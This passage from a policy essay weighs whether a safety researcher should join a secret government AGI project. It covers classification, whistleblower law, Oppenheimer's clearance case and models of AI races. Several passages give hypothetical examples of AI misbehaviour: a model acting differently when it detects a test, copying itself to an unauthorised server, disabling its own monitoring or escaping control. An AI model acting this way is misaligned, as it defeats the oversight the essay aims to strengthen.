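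Congress could make the centre harder for a president to dismantle after an unwelcome result by establishing it in law. A bill that a House committee considered in June would do this and raise the centre's funding to $20 million. A more ambitious draft would authorise $100 million and have the centre license private auditors. Even under that draft, a company would have to hire an auditor but could ignore the auditor's advice.

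## What secrecy does to safety work, dissent and resignation

Officials told CAISSI's testers to stop publishing, and could let them resume at any time. Classification is harder to undo. It binds each staff member personally, even after they leave, and they can face prison for violating it. Someone inside a classified project sees less of the system, has fewer people to ask about a worrying result and can tell outsiders very little if they resign.

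### Why a project would keep secrets

A model's weights are files, and a rival who copies them gets the model without paying to train it. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Jeremie and Edouard Harris interviewed more than 100 people, including AI company staff and intelligence professionals. Company insiders told them that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading American models. Researchers at one company joked that they were the leading Chinese AI lab, because China was probably spying on everything they did. Outsiders can't check these anonymous accounts, but some cases are public, such as that of the former Google engineer who passed AI trade secrets to Chinese firms.

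Theft also makes accidents more likely. It pushes leaders to hurry, as in Aschenbrenner's example, and a thief might run the model without its developers' safeguards.

The relative openness of Los Alamos helped its scientists build the bomb quickly, but it also made the project more vulnerable to spying. Oppenheimer let them discuss their work across divisions, although Groves would have preferred to keep them apart. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, had come with the British team, as Rotblat had. He gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy of it.

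The argument for secrecy is strongest for weights and training methods. A warning that some kind of training produces deceptive models would help a thief much less. The United States might even want China to have it, since a system that escaped from a Chinese project could do damage anywhere. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, spoke publicly about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, partly so that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. Officials have little reason to share such information routinely, because they can expect blame for releasing too much but seldom for withholding a useful warning.

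A state project could improve communication between staff and the government. A former researcher told the Harrises that AI companies were cracking down on staff they suspected of talking to the government. In a state project, cleared staff could show their evidence to officials on site.

### Judging a system from one compartment

Compartmentation limits the damage a spy like Fuchs can do, but it also limits what a safety researcher can notice. Suppose one team finds that a model behaves differently when it detects a test, while a team in another compartment is about to let the same model manage the project's computers. Each team might reasonably carry on, given what it knows. Someone who knew both facts would realise that the tests are a poor guide to how the model will behave when it manages those computers.

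A project with ten compartments has 45 pairs of compartments, and a researcher with access to three compartments can compare findings in only three of those pairs. If a danger is visible only to someone who combines findings from two compartments, and any pair is equally likely, that researcher has a one-in-fifteen chance of being able to see it. Access to eight compartments raises the chance to 62 per cent. At least a few safety staff therefore need access to nearly everything, and that access also makes them the people a foreign intelligence service would most like to recruit.

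The Soviet nuclear industry kept safety information from people who needed it. In 1975 a partial meltdown at a reactor near Leningrad revealed dangerous features of the reactor's design. The authorities kept the accident secret, and the operators of the same type of reactor at Chernobyl had not learned of these dangers when one of theirs exploded in 1986.

Secrecy also makes mistakes in safety research harder to catch. When Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI published their work on using weak models to supervise stronger ones, researchers elsewhere could repeat the experiments on other models. In a classified project, only another cleared team could repeat an experiment, and it would probably answer to the same director. Few researchers would be available for this work. According to *America's Superintelligence Project*, a large fraction of researchers at the leading American companies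 are Chinese nationals, who could not normally get a clearance. Some of the people most worried about the project would also refuse to join it.

When safety results are secret, other projects can't learn from them. Feynman's warning at Oak Ridge about uranium in solution stayed secret for years, and other countries discovered some of the same physics through accidents. *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin et al., 2000) lists 22 accidental chain reactions in processing plants around the world. Of these, 21 involved solutions or slurries, and 13 happened in Soviet or Russian plants. Sharing the warning would have given other plants a better chance of avoiding such accidents, though it would not have prevented them all, since Oak Ridge itself had one in 1958.

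### Review before publication

People who get access to the most sensitive intelligence promise that, for the rest of their lives, they will submit anything they write on related subjects for government review before publishing it. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon in 1977 without submitting it. The government did not claim in court that the book contained classified information, but in 1980 the Supreme Court made him hand over everything he had earned from it. Five former officials later challenged the review system as too slow and too vague. A federal appeals court rejected their case in 2021, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it.

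Reviewers are supposed to remove only classified material, but they also control the timing. If a former insider writes an article about a bill and the review takes four months, Congress may already have voted. Reviewers can also object to facts the public already knows. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) made *Scientific American* cut passages from a hydrogen bomb article by Hans Bethe, who had advised Los Alamos. The AEC also had 3,000 printed copies burned. Bethe's editor said the passages contained nothing new.

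### Voice and exit

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the best-known account of how people respond when an organisation goes wrong. They can object from within, which Hirschman called voice, or leave, which he called exit. Managers listen more carefully to someone who might leave, but if leaving is too easy, the people most likely to object may go before they have tried to change anything.

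Secrecy weakens a threat to resign because the project's leaders have less reason to worry about what the departing person will say. Suppose a director cares only about time, and losing a specialist would delay the project by four weeks. If the specialist could explain the resignation publicly, there might also be a one-in-three chance of an investigation that stopped work for twelve weeks, which adds four weeks on average. The director should then accept a delay of up to eight weeks to keep the specialist, but only up to four if the reason for resigning has to stay secret.

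The threat of resignation keeps some force because cleared specialists are hard to replace. A group could delay the project longer by resigning together, but its members would have to discuss their reasons first. Compartmentation or a direct order like the one Rotblat received may prevent that.

Daniel Kokotajlo had more freedom to speak when he left OpenAI in 2024 than a researcher leaving a classified project would have. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how he risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after the press took up the story. A person who reveals classified information to the press can go to prison, and American courts do not let defendants argue that the public needed to know.

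Hirschman also explained why people stay too long. An official who resigns over a dangerous policy still has to live with its consequences, whereas someone who stops buying a bad car escapes its faults. The worse the policy becomes, the stronger the case for staying to prevent something worse. He was thinking partly of officials who stayed in government while privately opposing the Vietnam War. An insider who believes a project might end in catastrophe could use the same argument to justify staying through almost anything.

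### Where an insider can take a warning

An American insider who sees a grave danger would normally tell a supervisor first, because the supervisor can fix the problem fastest. If the supervisor does nothing or is the problem, the insider can next go to an inspector general, who investigates an agency from within and can receive classified evidence. The insider may also be able to go to Congress, usually through the House and Senate intelligence committees.

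The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 lets intelligence staff report an "urgent concern" to Congress through the inspector general. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the report is credible, and the head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not find the report credible, the employee may approach the committees directly, but must first tell the agency and follow its instructions for handling secrets.

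This procedure failed in 2019, when an intelligence officer complained about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but Justice Department lawyers disagreed, and the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from the committees. They received it 44 days after the officer filed it, and only after a public row. Trump dismissed the inspector general in April 2020. In January 2025 he dismissed about 17 other inspectors general in one night. A judge later ruled those dismissals unlawful but did not give them their jobs back.

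The law also excludes "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters" from its definition of an urgent concern. An insider has a good case if they report that a model copied itself to an unauthorised server, but if they report that the project is moving too fast to be safe, they may be told that this is a difference of opinion.

If the Pentagon runs the project, the congressional intelligence committees may be the wrong place for a researcher to take concerns. For its most restricted programmes, the Pentagon can brief only the chair and the senior minority-party member of each of four defence committees. Only eight people would then be briefed, and few of them are likely to know much about AI.

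These channels do not protect everyone who uses them. Thomas Drake, a senior official at the National Security Agency, gave evidence to Pentagon investigators about a wasteful surveillance programme, and their 2004 report supported much of the complaint. He later talked to a newspaper reporter. Prosecutors charged him in 2010 with offences that carried up to 35 years in prison. The next year, by which time he had lost his career, they dropped all the charges in exchange for a guilty plea to a misdemeanour.

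The law that protects an insider from reprisals depends on the employer.

| Who employs the insider | Main protection | Important gaps |
|---|---|---|
| A federal agency outside the intelligence community | Whistleblower Protection Act, 5 U.S.C. 2302 | The president can exclude a unit that mainly does foreign intelligence work. |
| An intelligence agency or one of its contractors | 50 U.S.C. 3234 | The president is responsible for enforcement, and the law does not provide for a lawsuit. |
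| A contractor to the Pentagon or to most civilian agencies | 10 U.S.C. 4701 for the Pentagon, 41 U.S.C. 4712 for the civilian agencies | Neither statute covers work for intelligence agencies. An ordinary supervisor may not count as a protected recipient. |
| An AI company without a federal contract | State law, such as California's SB 53 | Most states protect only reports that someone broke the law. |

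A government could change an insider's rights by moving a project from the Pentagon to an intelligence agency, even if the insider's work stayed the same. A researcher considering a post should ask which statute applies and whether a reorganisation would change that.

Contractor staff at the intelligence agencies gained whistleblower protection only in 2018, according to *Whistleblowing Statutory Protections Selected Excerpts* from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Intelligence staff who suffer reprisals first complain to their own agency's inspector general, and can then ask the intelligence community's inspector general to review the case, ODNI says. But inspectors general cannot force an agency to put things right, and the law provides no explicit remedy if someone exposes a whistleblower's identity, according to *Strengthening Protections for Intelligence Community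 Whistleblowers* by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group.

Defence contractor staff have stronger rights on paper. National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* explains that they have three years to complain to the inspector general and can later sue their employer before a jury. They can win back their job and lost pay, and no employment contract can waive these rights. The Pentagon statute that grants them probably protects the cleared OpenAI researchers described in the company's agreement, unless they work for an agency such as the NSA.

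### A danger that may not be specific enough

All the federal statutes in the table protect warnings of "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. This protection is useful for AI because a company or agency can create such a danger without breaking any law. But researchers of whistleblower law disagree about how well the test fits AI.

Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the existing legal standard for protecting disclosures could be difficult to satisfy, since experts disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is and when it might happen. She cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. Sayidali and colleagues are more confident in the existing wording, noting that Congress has used it for decades and that courts have not made employees wait for a catastrophe before speaking.

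Courts usually consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be. A report that a model disabled its own monitoring twice last week should be strong on all three counts. A researcher who thinks the next model has a 3 per cent chance of escaping within two years is reporting a very serious harm, but its probability is low and its timing is vague. Until courts decide a case of this kind, an insider would do well to report the concrete event before explaining the larger fear.

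Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a formal dissent channel inside the project, but the federal office that handles civil servants' complaints has called it "untested" whether the law protects people who use such channels. Hastings-Woodhouse also says that fear of retaliation has often kept staff from using them.

### Congress and the White House in late 2026

After Democrats won both chambers in November, the White House began tightening control over what Congress hears. The White House counsel told agencies to get approval before agreeing to appear before Congress, according to the Associated Press report *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). On 20 November Trump signed executive order 14438, which requires federal contractors to tell the White House immediately when Congress asks about their work or communications with the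 executive branch, and to withhold whatever officials say is privileged. Companies that refuse could lose their contracts.

The order does not mention employees and cannot override the statutes that protect them. A researcher at a defence contractor may still take a protected warning to a member of Congress without asking the company, though classified evidence must go to someone cleared to receive it, in a secure place. But managers threatened with the loss of a contract may treat an employee's visit to Congress as a breach of the order. If they punish the employee, they might argue that officials told them to. The statutes allow that defence only when the official's instruction was mandatory and lawful. According to National Law Review, no court has decided whether an instruction under the new order could qualify.

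The company itself has less protection than its staff. In FedScoop's *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*, procurement law scholar Jessica Tillipman called the order "clearly unconstitutional". She also noted that whistleblower law does not stop the government from ending a contract because the company answered Congress.

At the start of December, there was still no federal law specifically protecting whistleblowers at AI companies. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would bar companies from retaliating against employees and independent contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of the law or a company's failure to deal with a specific danger. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reported in November that Grassley had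 tried to pass the bill quickly by unanimous consent in late September, but that it was still pending.

Grassley and Senator Chris Coons have also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported that the bill's passage was uncertain this year because the parties disagreed about military spending and Iran. Lau and colleagues wrote that negotiations over its final contents were still under way on 1 December. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January will have to start again. In October, three House members introduced a separate bill to protect people who report wrongdoing at companies the Federal Trade Commission oversees, according to Office of Rep. Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan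 Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026).

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the most relevant state law. It protects company employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious AI incidents, so it covers many safety researchers. But the danger they report has to be catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. New York's general employment law is unusual in protecting reports of public dangers even when nobody has broken a law. In Utah, a bill that would have let AI whistleblowers sue died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

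Congress might also override some of these state rules. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the safety of the most powerful models, would replace the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal ones. Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, proposed in November to let more protective state laws stand, but the other sponsor had not agreed.

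None of these state laws could authorise an employee to reveal classified information. They would help most where a company sells ordinary models to the government, and would hardly help at all in a centralised government project.

### Losing the clearance

Withdrawing an insider's clearance may silence them as effectively as firing them, and it looks routine.

Courts rarely review the reasons for denying or suspending a security clearance. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine base, had lost his job after the Navy denied him a clearance. The Supreme Court ruled five to three that the board that hears civil servants' appeals could check whether the Navy had followed its procedures, but not whether the denial was justified. In 2000 a federal appeals court applied the same rule to a State Department employee who said officials had suspended his clearance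 because he was a whistleblower.

There is a reasonable argument for keeping judges out of clearance decisions. They know little about foreign spies, and an agency may have to act on a suspicion it could never prove in open court. But the rule also protects an official who invents the suspicion. Congress has made it illegal to use clearance decisions to punish lawful disclosures, but an employee can appeal only within the executive branch, and the statute gives no right to take the result to court.

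Most clearance decisions have nothing to do with dissent, but political leaders sometimes revoke clearances publicly. In August 2025 the director of national intelligence revoked the clearances of 37 current and former officials, accusing them of politicising intelligence.

### Oppenheimer and the hydrogen bomb

Robert Oppenheimer lost his clearance after giving advice the government had asked for. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, Edward Teller and others pressed for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which might be a thousand times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The Atomic Energy Commission asked Oppenheimer's General Advisory Committee for its opinion.

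The eight members who met on 29 and 30 October all advised against a crash programme, although they thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years. They argued that the programme would take reactor capacity from ordinary atomic bombs, that those were enough to deter the Soviet Union, and that the new bomb's main use would be to kill civilians in huge numbers. Six wanted the United States to promise never to build it. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the promise to depend on whether the Soviet Union would make the same one.

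The committee also asked the government to declassify enough about the weapon to explain its policy to the public. Almost everything about the bomb was secret, so only perhaps a hundred people took part in the argument. The bomb's advocates had good access to the military and Congress. On 31 January 1950, three months after the committee met, Truman approved the programme in a meeting that lasted about seven minutes.

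Oppenheimer thought about resigning. He said that Secretary of State Dean Acheson sent word asking him not to resign or to say anything in public that would upset matters. Oppenheimer stayed on the committee until 1952 and helped with the weapon after Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a much better design in 1951. The first full test was in November 1952.

A year later William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower cut Oppenheimer off from secret information, and the AEC drew up charges. Kenneth Nichols, by then the commission's general manager, signed them. In 1945 he had recommended forwarding the Chicago petition because doing so would help to control the scientists. Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's communist friends and relatives, whom the government had known about for years, and the false story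 he told security officers in 1943 about an approach on behalf of the Soviets. But they also included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

At the hearing in April and May 1954, secrecy favoured the prosecution. The commission's lawyer had a clearance and the FBI's files. Oppenheimer's lawyers had neither, and had to leave the room when secret evidence came up. The FBI had also been listening to Oppenheimer's telephone calls with them.

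Two of the three board members voted against Oppenheimer. They found that he was loyal and had not urged other scientists to avoid the programme. But they thought that more enthusiasm from him might have brought other scientists into the work, and that his attitude raised doubts about employing him on defence projects. On 29 June the AEC confirmed the result by four votes to one, a day before his contract was due to expire. The majority based its decision on his character and associations and said it was not punishing him for his opinions.

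Oppenheimer lost his clearance for more than his advice. Fermi and Rabi had called the weapon evil and kept their clearances, and Rabi succeeded him as chairman of the committee. But Oppenheimer had lied to security officers and made an enemy of Lewis Strauss, who chaired the AEC. His opinions gave people who already wanted to remove him another reason, and they used his past to do it. Anyone who plans to argue against a project's direction therefore has more reason than its supporters to follow the security rules carefully.

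Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm cancelled the 1954 decision in December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, because the AEC had used a flawed process and broken its own rules.

### Rules to set before going in

An insider needs a plan before receiving a clearance, while it is still possible to discuss it freely with friends and a lawyer.

When a test produces a serious result, the insider should write a dated memo on the project's approved system. The memo should describe the test, the result, the recommended action and who received the warning, and request a written reply by a set date. An inspector general can find the memo later, but may find no record of a spoken warning. The insider should never take classified notes home, even to protect them from a dishonest manager, because that is a crime and would let managers draw attention away from the warning. The insider can safely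 keep personal copies of the employment contract and anything written before joining the project.

**Whom to tell.** The plan should name specific people or offices for each step: a supervisor, someone outside the supervisor's chain of command, the right inspector general and the right congressional committee. The insider should learn how to reach each of them securely before there is an emergency. It also helps to find a lawyer who already has a clearance, since Oppenheimer's lawyers could not get one in time. It helps to set deadlines too, such as giving the supervisor a week to reply before going to the inspector general. If the danger is immediate, the insider should go to the supervisor and the inspector general on the same day.

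**When to leave.** Hirschman's officials could always find a reason to stay a little longer, so the triggers should be events that either happened or did not. An insider might decide to leave if:

- managers ask for a signature on a safety case but refuse access to the system it covers;
- the project restarts halted work without the approval its own rules require;
- the director tells legislators that the safety team approved something it had opposed, and does not correct the statement within 30 days;
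- two written warnings about serious danger go unanswered;
- the government removes the insider's right to brief the inspector general.

Before leaving, the insider should use the official channels one last time, because they will lose access to the evidence when they go. They should also have enough savings to live for a year without work, since a person who cannot afford to resign will probably reinterpret the conditions they set for resigning.

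If a researcher publishes their conditions for staying before they join, outsiders can learn something from a later resignation even if the reason is secret. The researcher might announce that they are joining because the project has promised an independent board and the right to stop a test, and that they will leave if it withdraws either. Suppose outsiders think the project has a 20 per cent chance of breaking a promise in a given year. They expect the researcher to leave in 90 per cent of such cases, and put the chance of leaving for ordinary reasons at 10 per cent in a year when the project keeps its promises. If the researcher then leaves, outsiders should raise their estimate of the chance that the project broke a promise to 69 per cent. If they had expected the researcher to leave after only 20 per cent of broken promises, the estimate would rise to just 33 per cent.

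The statement should contain only general conditions, and a lawyer should check it, because a prearranged signal that reveals a particular secret could be an illegal disclosure. The researcher should also promise to say so publicly if they leave for health, family or a better job, so that an unexplained departure remains informative.

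## Weighing the risk removed against the racing encouraged

A researcher who gets good terms and plans carefully for leaving can still make the world more dangerous by joining. The safety work may reduce the project's risk but also encourage the project's leaders, or their rivals, to go faster. Nobody has measured either effect in a state AGI project. Mathematical models of technology races show what the effects depend on, and a rough calculation shows how large one would have to be to outweigh the other.

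### When caution costs speed

Much of the later work builds on a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between zero and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so every precaution slows it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and that AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winning team's level of safety.

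A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 0, the teams don't care who wins. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, which is how the leaders in Shlegeris's "existential war" see it.

Suppose there are n teams, and none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing, so the team gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut only adds danger, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

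Armstrong and his co-authors also solve the model for better-informed teams. If each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 1 − nμ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)]. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team sets its safety at its lead divided by e, and the chance is 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)]. These two formulas hold when μ is small, and others cover larger values. With μ at 1, skipping every precaution gains a team as much as moving from the lowest capability to the highest, and the chances of disaster are:

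| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Reducing enmity always helps in this model, so an insider who persuades leaders that a rival's success would be tolerable may do more good than one who fixes a fault. Better information about the rival is less clearly helpful. The model's teams are safest when they know nothing, but the geopolitics unit that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would keep the project well informed. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) uses a later model to explain why information can have either effect. States may learn that they are far apart and feel less pressure to race, or that they are close and abandon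 their precautions. In that model, public knowledge is less dangerous than private knowledge unless a small lead almost decides the race.

The model also supports Shlegeris's advice to look for measures that slow a project only slightly. If safety research halved the speed lost to each precaution, the effect would be the same as doubling μ. For two bitter rivals, the risk would fall from 50 per cent to zero if they knew nothing about capabilities, and from 67 to 42 per cent if they knew everything. This assumes that both rivals get the improved precautions, but a secret project would probably keep them to itself.

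In a real race, the harm might also be less evenly shared. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that every team in the model gets zero after a disaster, which assumes that a disaster hurts them all equally. An AI that escaped all human control might do that, but developers would have more reason to be careful if their AI would wreck only their own country's military networks.

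### When better safety research leads to more risk

Robert Trager and several colleagues have studied how safety improvements might fail to make AI less risky. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which introduces an interactive version of their model, describes a hypothetical breakthrough that makes many AI systems easier to align at little cost. Every company and government hears about it, yet several years later the systems they deploy are as risky as before. The explanation is risk compensation, the tendency to take more risks when an activity becomes safer. Drivers with seat belts may do this a little, but companies and states have an added incentive because they are competing with rivals.

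A safety improvement could even increase the risk of disaster. For example, a project might have a choice between deploying a cautious version of its system, with a 2 per cent chance of disaster, and a more powerful version, with a 10 per cent chance. Its leaders will accept up to 6 per cent for the extra power, so they choose the cautious version. Then the safety team halves both risks. The powerful version now has a 5 per cent chance of disaster, so the leaders deploy it, and the risk they run rises from 2 to 5 per cent.

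The result reverses if the improvement is large enough. If the team had cut both risks by nine-tenths, the powerful version would have had a 1 per cent chance of disaster, which is lower than the project's original risk. The team would also have helped if the leaders had been reckless enough to use the powerful version from the start, because its work would have halved the risk from 10 to 5 per cent.

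Modeling Cooperation makes the same point about developers at a "performance boundary", where making the system more powerful would be too expensive. They can't easily trade extra safety for extra power, so any safety improvement reduces the risk. Developers who care little about safety are the most likely to be at this boundary. A small safety improvement may therefore do more good in a reckless project than in a fairly careful one, which strengthens the case for joining the reckless one. The model leaves out improvements that move the boundary by making new kinds of system possible, as critics say reinforcement learning from human feedback did.

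Most risk compensation is probably partial. In this model, an improvement increases the total risk only if it works at every level of performance and the winner depends on performance in a particular mathematical way. Modeling Cooperation considers this combination highly unlikely in practice. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races between states by Eoghan Stafford, Trager and Allan Dafoe, also finds that the effect depends on the competitors' positions. According to GovAI's summary, a moderately hostile state that is behind will not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

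*Racing to the Precipice* gives a more hopeful answer because it assumes that better safety research makes precautions slow a team down less, so the team gains less by skipping them. In Trager's model, better research instead makes the technology safer, so a team gives up less safety by making it more powerful. An insider who wants to avoid risk compensation should therefore prefer a monitor that does little to slow the project over a fix that mainly makes the most powerful system easier to deploy.

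More money for the whole project can also reduce safety, even if the safety team gets its usual share. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, assume that a developer divides its computing power between performance (x) and safety (y):

- performance: p = B × x^β
- safety: s = A × y^α × p^(−θ)

Here s is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so the chance of avoiding one is s/(1 + s). A and B are constants, and α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing power. θ, the most important number, measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more powerful. A developer's chance of winning is its share of all developers' total performance.

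If a developer multiplies both x and y by c, it multiplies its odds of avoiding disaster by c^(α − θβ), so the odds get worse when θ is greater than α/β. With α and β both at 0.5 and θ at 1.5, doubling the budget turns odds of 9 to 1 into about 7.6 to 1, and the chance of disaster rises from 10 to 11.7 per cent. With θ at 0.5, the same doubling lowers the chance of disaster to 8.5 per cent. Jensen and colleagues find the same threshold when identical developers compete, where more expensive computing makes the race safer if and only if θ is greater than α/β.

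Nobody knows θ for AGI, and Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that there is far less research on how safety improves with computing power than on how performance does. But their formula still helps with the dispute over the safety team's share of computing power. If θ is high, a constant share is not enough, and the team should ask for one that grows with the project.

### Would one project race less than several?

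In the same model, the race can become very safe if one developer gets computing power so cheaply that its competitors practically can't compete, because that developer can then be careful and still win. A small subsidy may make the race more dangerous, because it makes the developer more competitive without giving it a comfortable lead. Someone who wants a single national project for safety's sake therefore has to show that its lead would be large.

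A single Western AGI project would end the race between Western companies, but in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research organisation Forethought expects this to help less than it seems. Teams inside the project might still compete, and regulation could restrain separate companies instead. Competition also does some good. Companies inspect one another's systems, and they publish safety research partly to look more responsible than their rivals. A safety researcher inside a single project could no longer use that argument for publishing.

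The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. The United States might increase its lead by pooling its computing power, and so be able to pause later. But bureaucracy could slow the project down, and China might respond by centralising its own AI work, trying harder to steal the model or blockading Taiwan. The United States might not pause even with a larger lead. If the government had justified the project by the need to beat China, stopping would be politically difficult, so the leaders an insider had to persuade might be less willing to listen.

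Centralising could fail to reduce the danger if it replaces several companies that can tolerate one another's success with two national projects that can't. In Armstrong and colleagues' first formula, which applies when nobody knows any team's capability, the risk depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity. Five teams with an enmity of 0.4 therefore face the same 50 per cent chance of disaster as two teams with an enmity of 1.

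Forethought's best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good, mainly because it would give a few people too much power, but it calls the overall effect very unclear. It puts the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment at less than 10 per cent. Someone with a higher estimate would give more weight to anything that slowed the race.

### The Manhattan trap

Even a single Western project would have a foreign rival. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reasons for racing that rival are also reasons not to. Supporters of a race assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act to protect themselves. If both assumptions are true, the rival has good reason to attack the project before it succeeds. A system powerful enough to defeat every other military would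 also threaten its own country if it escaped control, and it would probably arrive through very fast progress, which leaves the least time to develop methods of control. Even if the project controlled the system, the few people in charge could use it to overpower everyone else at home.

Someone can avoid this conclusion by rejecting its assumptions. Chessen and Martell, for example, doubt that AGI would be a wonder weapon. If they are right, however, coming second is less dangerous and the hurry is harder to justify.

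The argument also complicates work on security, the issue on which safety researchers inside the project can most easily agree with its leaders. Tighter security helps to contain the model, but it could also make war more likely, because a rival that can't keep up by stealing the system may decide that it has to attack.

Katzke and Futerman think the two states are in a trust dilemma, where each would prefer to hold back if it expected the other to do the same. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 1 + p. A state should therefore hold back whenever p is above one in nine, or about 11 per cent, so inspections would not have to be close to perfect.

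That threshold depends heavily on the reward for racing alone. If the reward were 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be at least 50 per cent confident that its rival wouldn't race. If it were more than 10, the state would do better to race, whatever its rival did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. Officials who think as Clayton does may believe they are in a prisoner's dilemma. An insider with evidence that the system can't be controlled could lower the reward they expect from winning.

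Evidence of danger may still not be enough to stop leaders from racing. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race however large the catastrophe would be. This makes sense if leaders are sure that the rival will build the system anyway, because they then expect the same disaster whether they race or not, and making it look worse does not change their choice. To hold back, they would also need some confidence that the rival would stop.

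*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies what that confidence requires. Two firms, which could also represent states, keep improving a technology until each decides to stop for good. The danger depends on the more advanced firm's technology and ends when both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop before the risk gets much worse than the profits justify. If they find out slowly enough, both may keep going until disaster is certain. When trust is very low, that is the only possible outcome. At moderate levels of trust, finding out somewhat faster can make things worse, because each firm waits for the other to stop first.

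States running secret projects would find it hard to tell whether the others had stopped. This is a strong reason for a safety researcher inside one of these projects to work on verification, even though that work doesn't fix any flaws in the project's own system. But a researcher who made detection only a little faster could not be sure of helping.

Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a country is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If the country holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build the system, which it considers as bad as its own loss of control, whether or not China controls the system. It therefore goes ahead. If the country's own risk in their example were instead 25 per cent, it would hold back. If safety staff then reduced that risk to 15 per cent, its leaders would go ahead and think themselves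 safer. But if China would lose control in only half of the cases in which it built the system, the chance of anyone losing control would have risen from 10 to 15 per cent.

### An illustrative estimate

The numbers in this estimate are invented to show how the calculation works and which disagreements matter most, and are not a forecast.

Assume that the project has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A researcher has a safety measure in mind, with a 50 per cent chance that the project adopts it, and it would remove 10 per cent of the risk. The expected benefit is:

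0.20 × 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.010, or 1 percentage point.

Against this, there is a 5 per cent chance that having safety staff gives leaders the cover to proceed when they would otherwise have paused. Proceeding adds 15 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. The expected cost is:

0.05 × 0.15 = 0.0075, or 0.75 of a percentage point.

The researcher reduces the risk by a quarter of a percentage point overall. The benefit and the cost would be equal if the chance of tipping the leaders were about 6.7 per cent, uncomfortably close to the 5 per cent assumed. Risk compensation could also lead the researcher to do net harm, if the leaders responded to the measure by building a more powerful system and this undid more than a quarter of the benefit.

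People who disagree about how likely a catastrophe is may still agree on whether the researcher should join. In this example, the added risk of proceeding is three-quarters of the baseline risk. If that ratio stays the same, lowering the assumed baseline from 20 to 4 per cent reduces both the benefit and the harm of joining to a fifth, so the benefit is still larger. The answer depends much more on whether the project would adopt the measure and whether its leaders need the cover.

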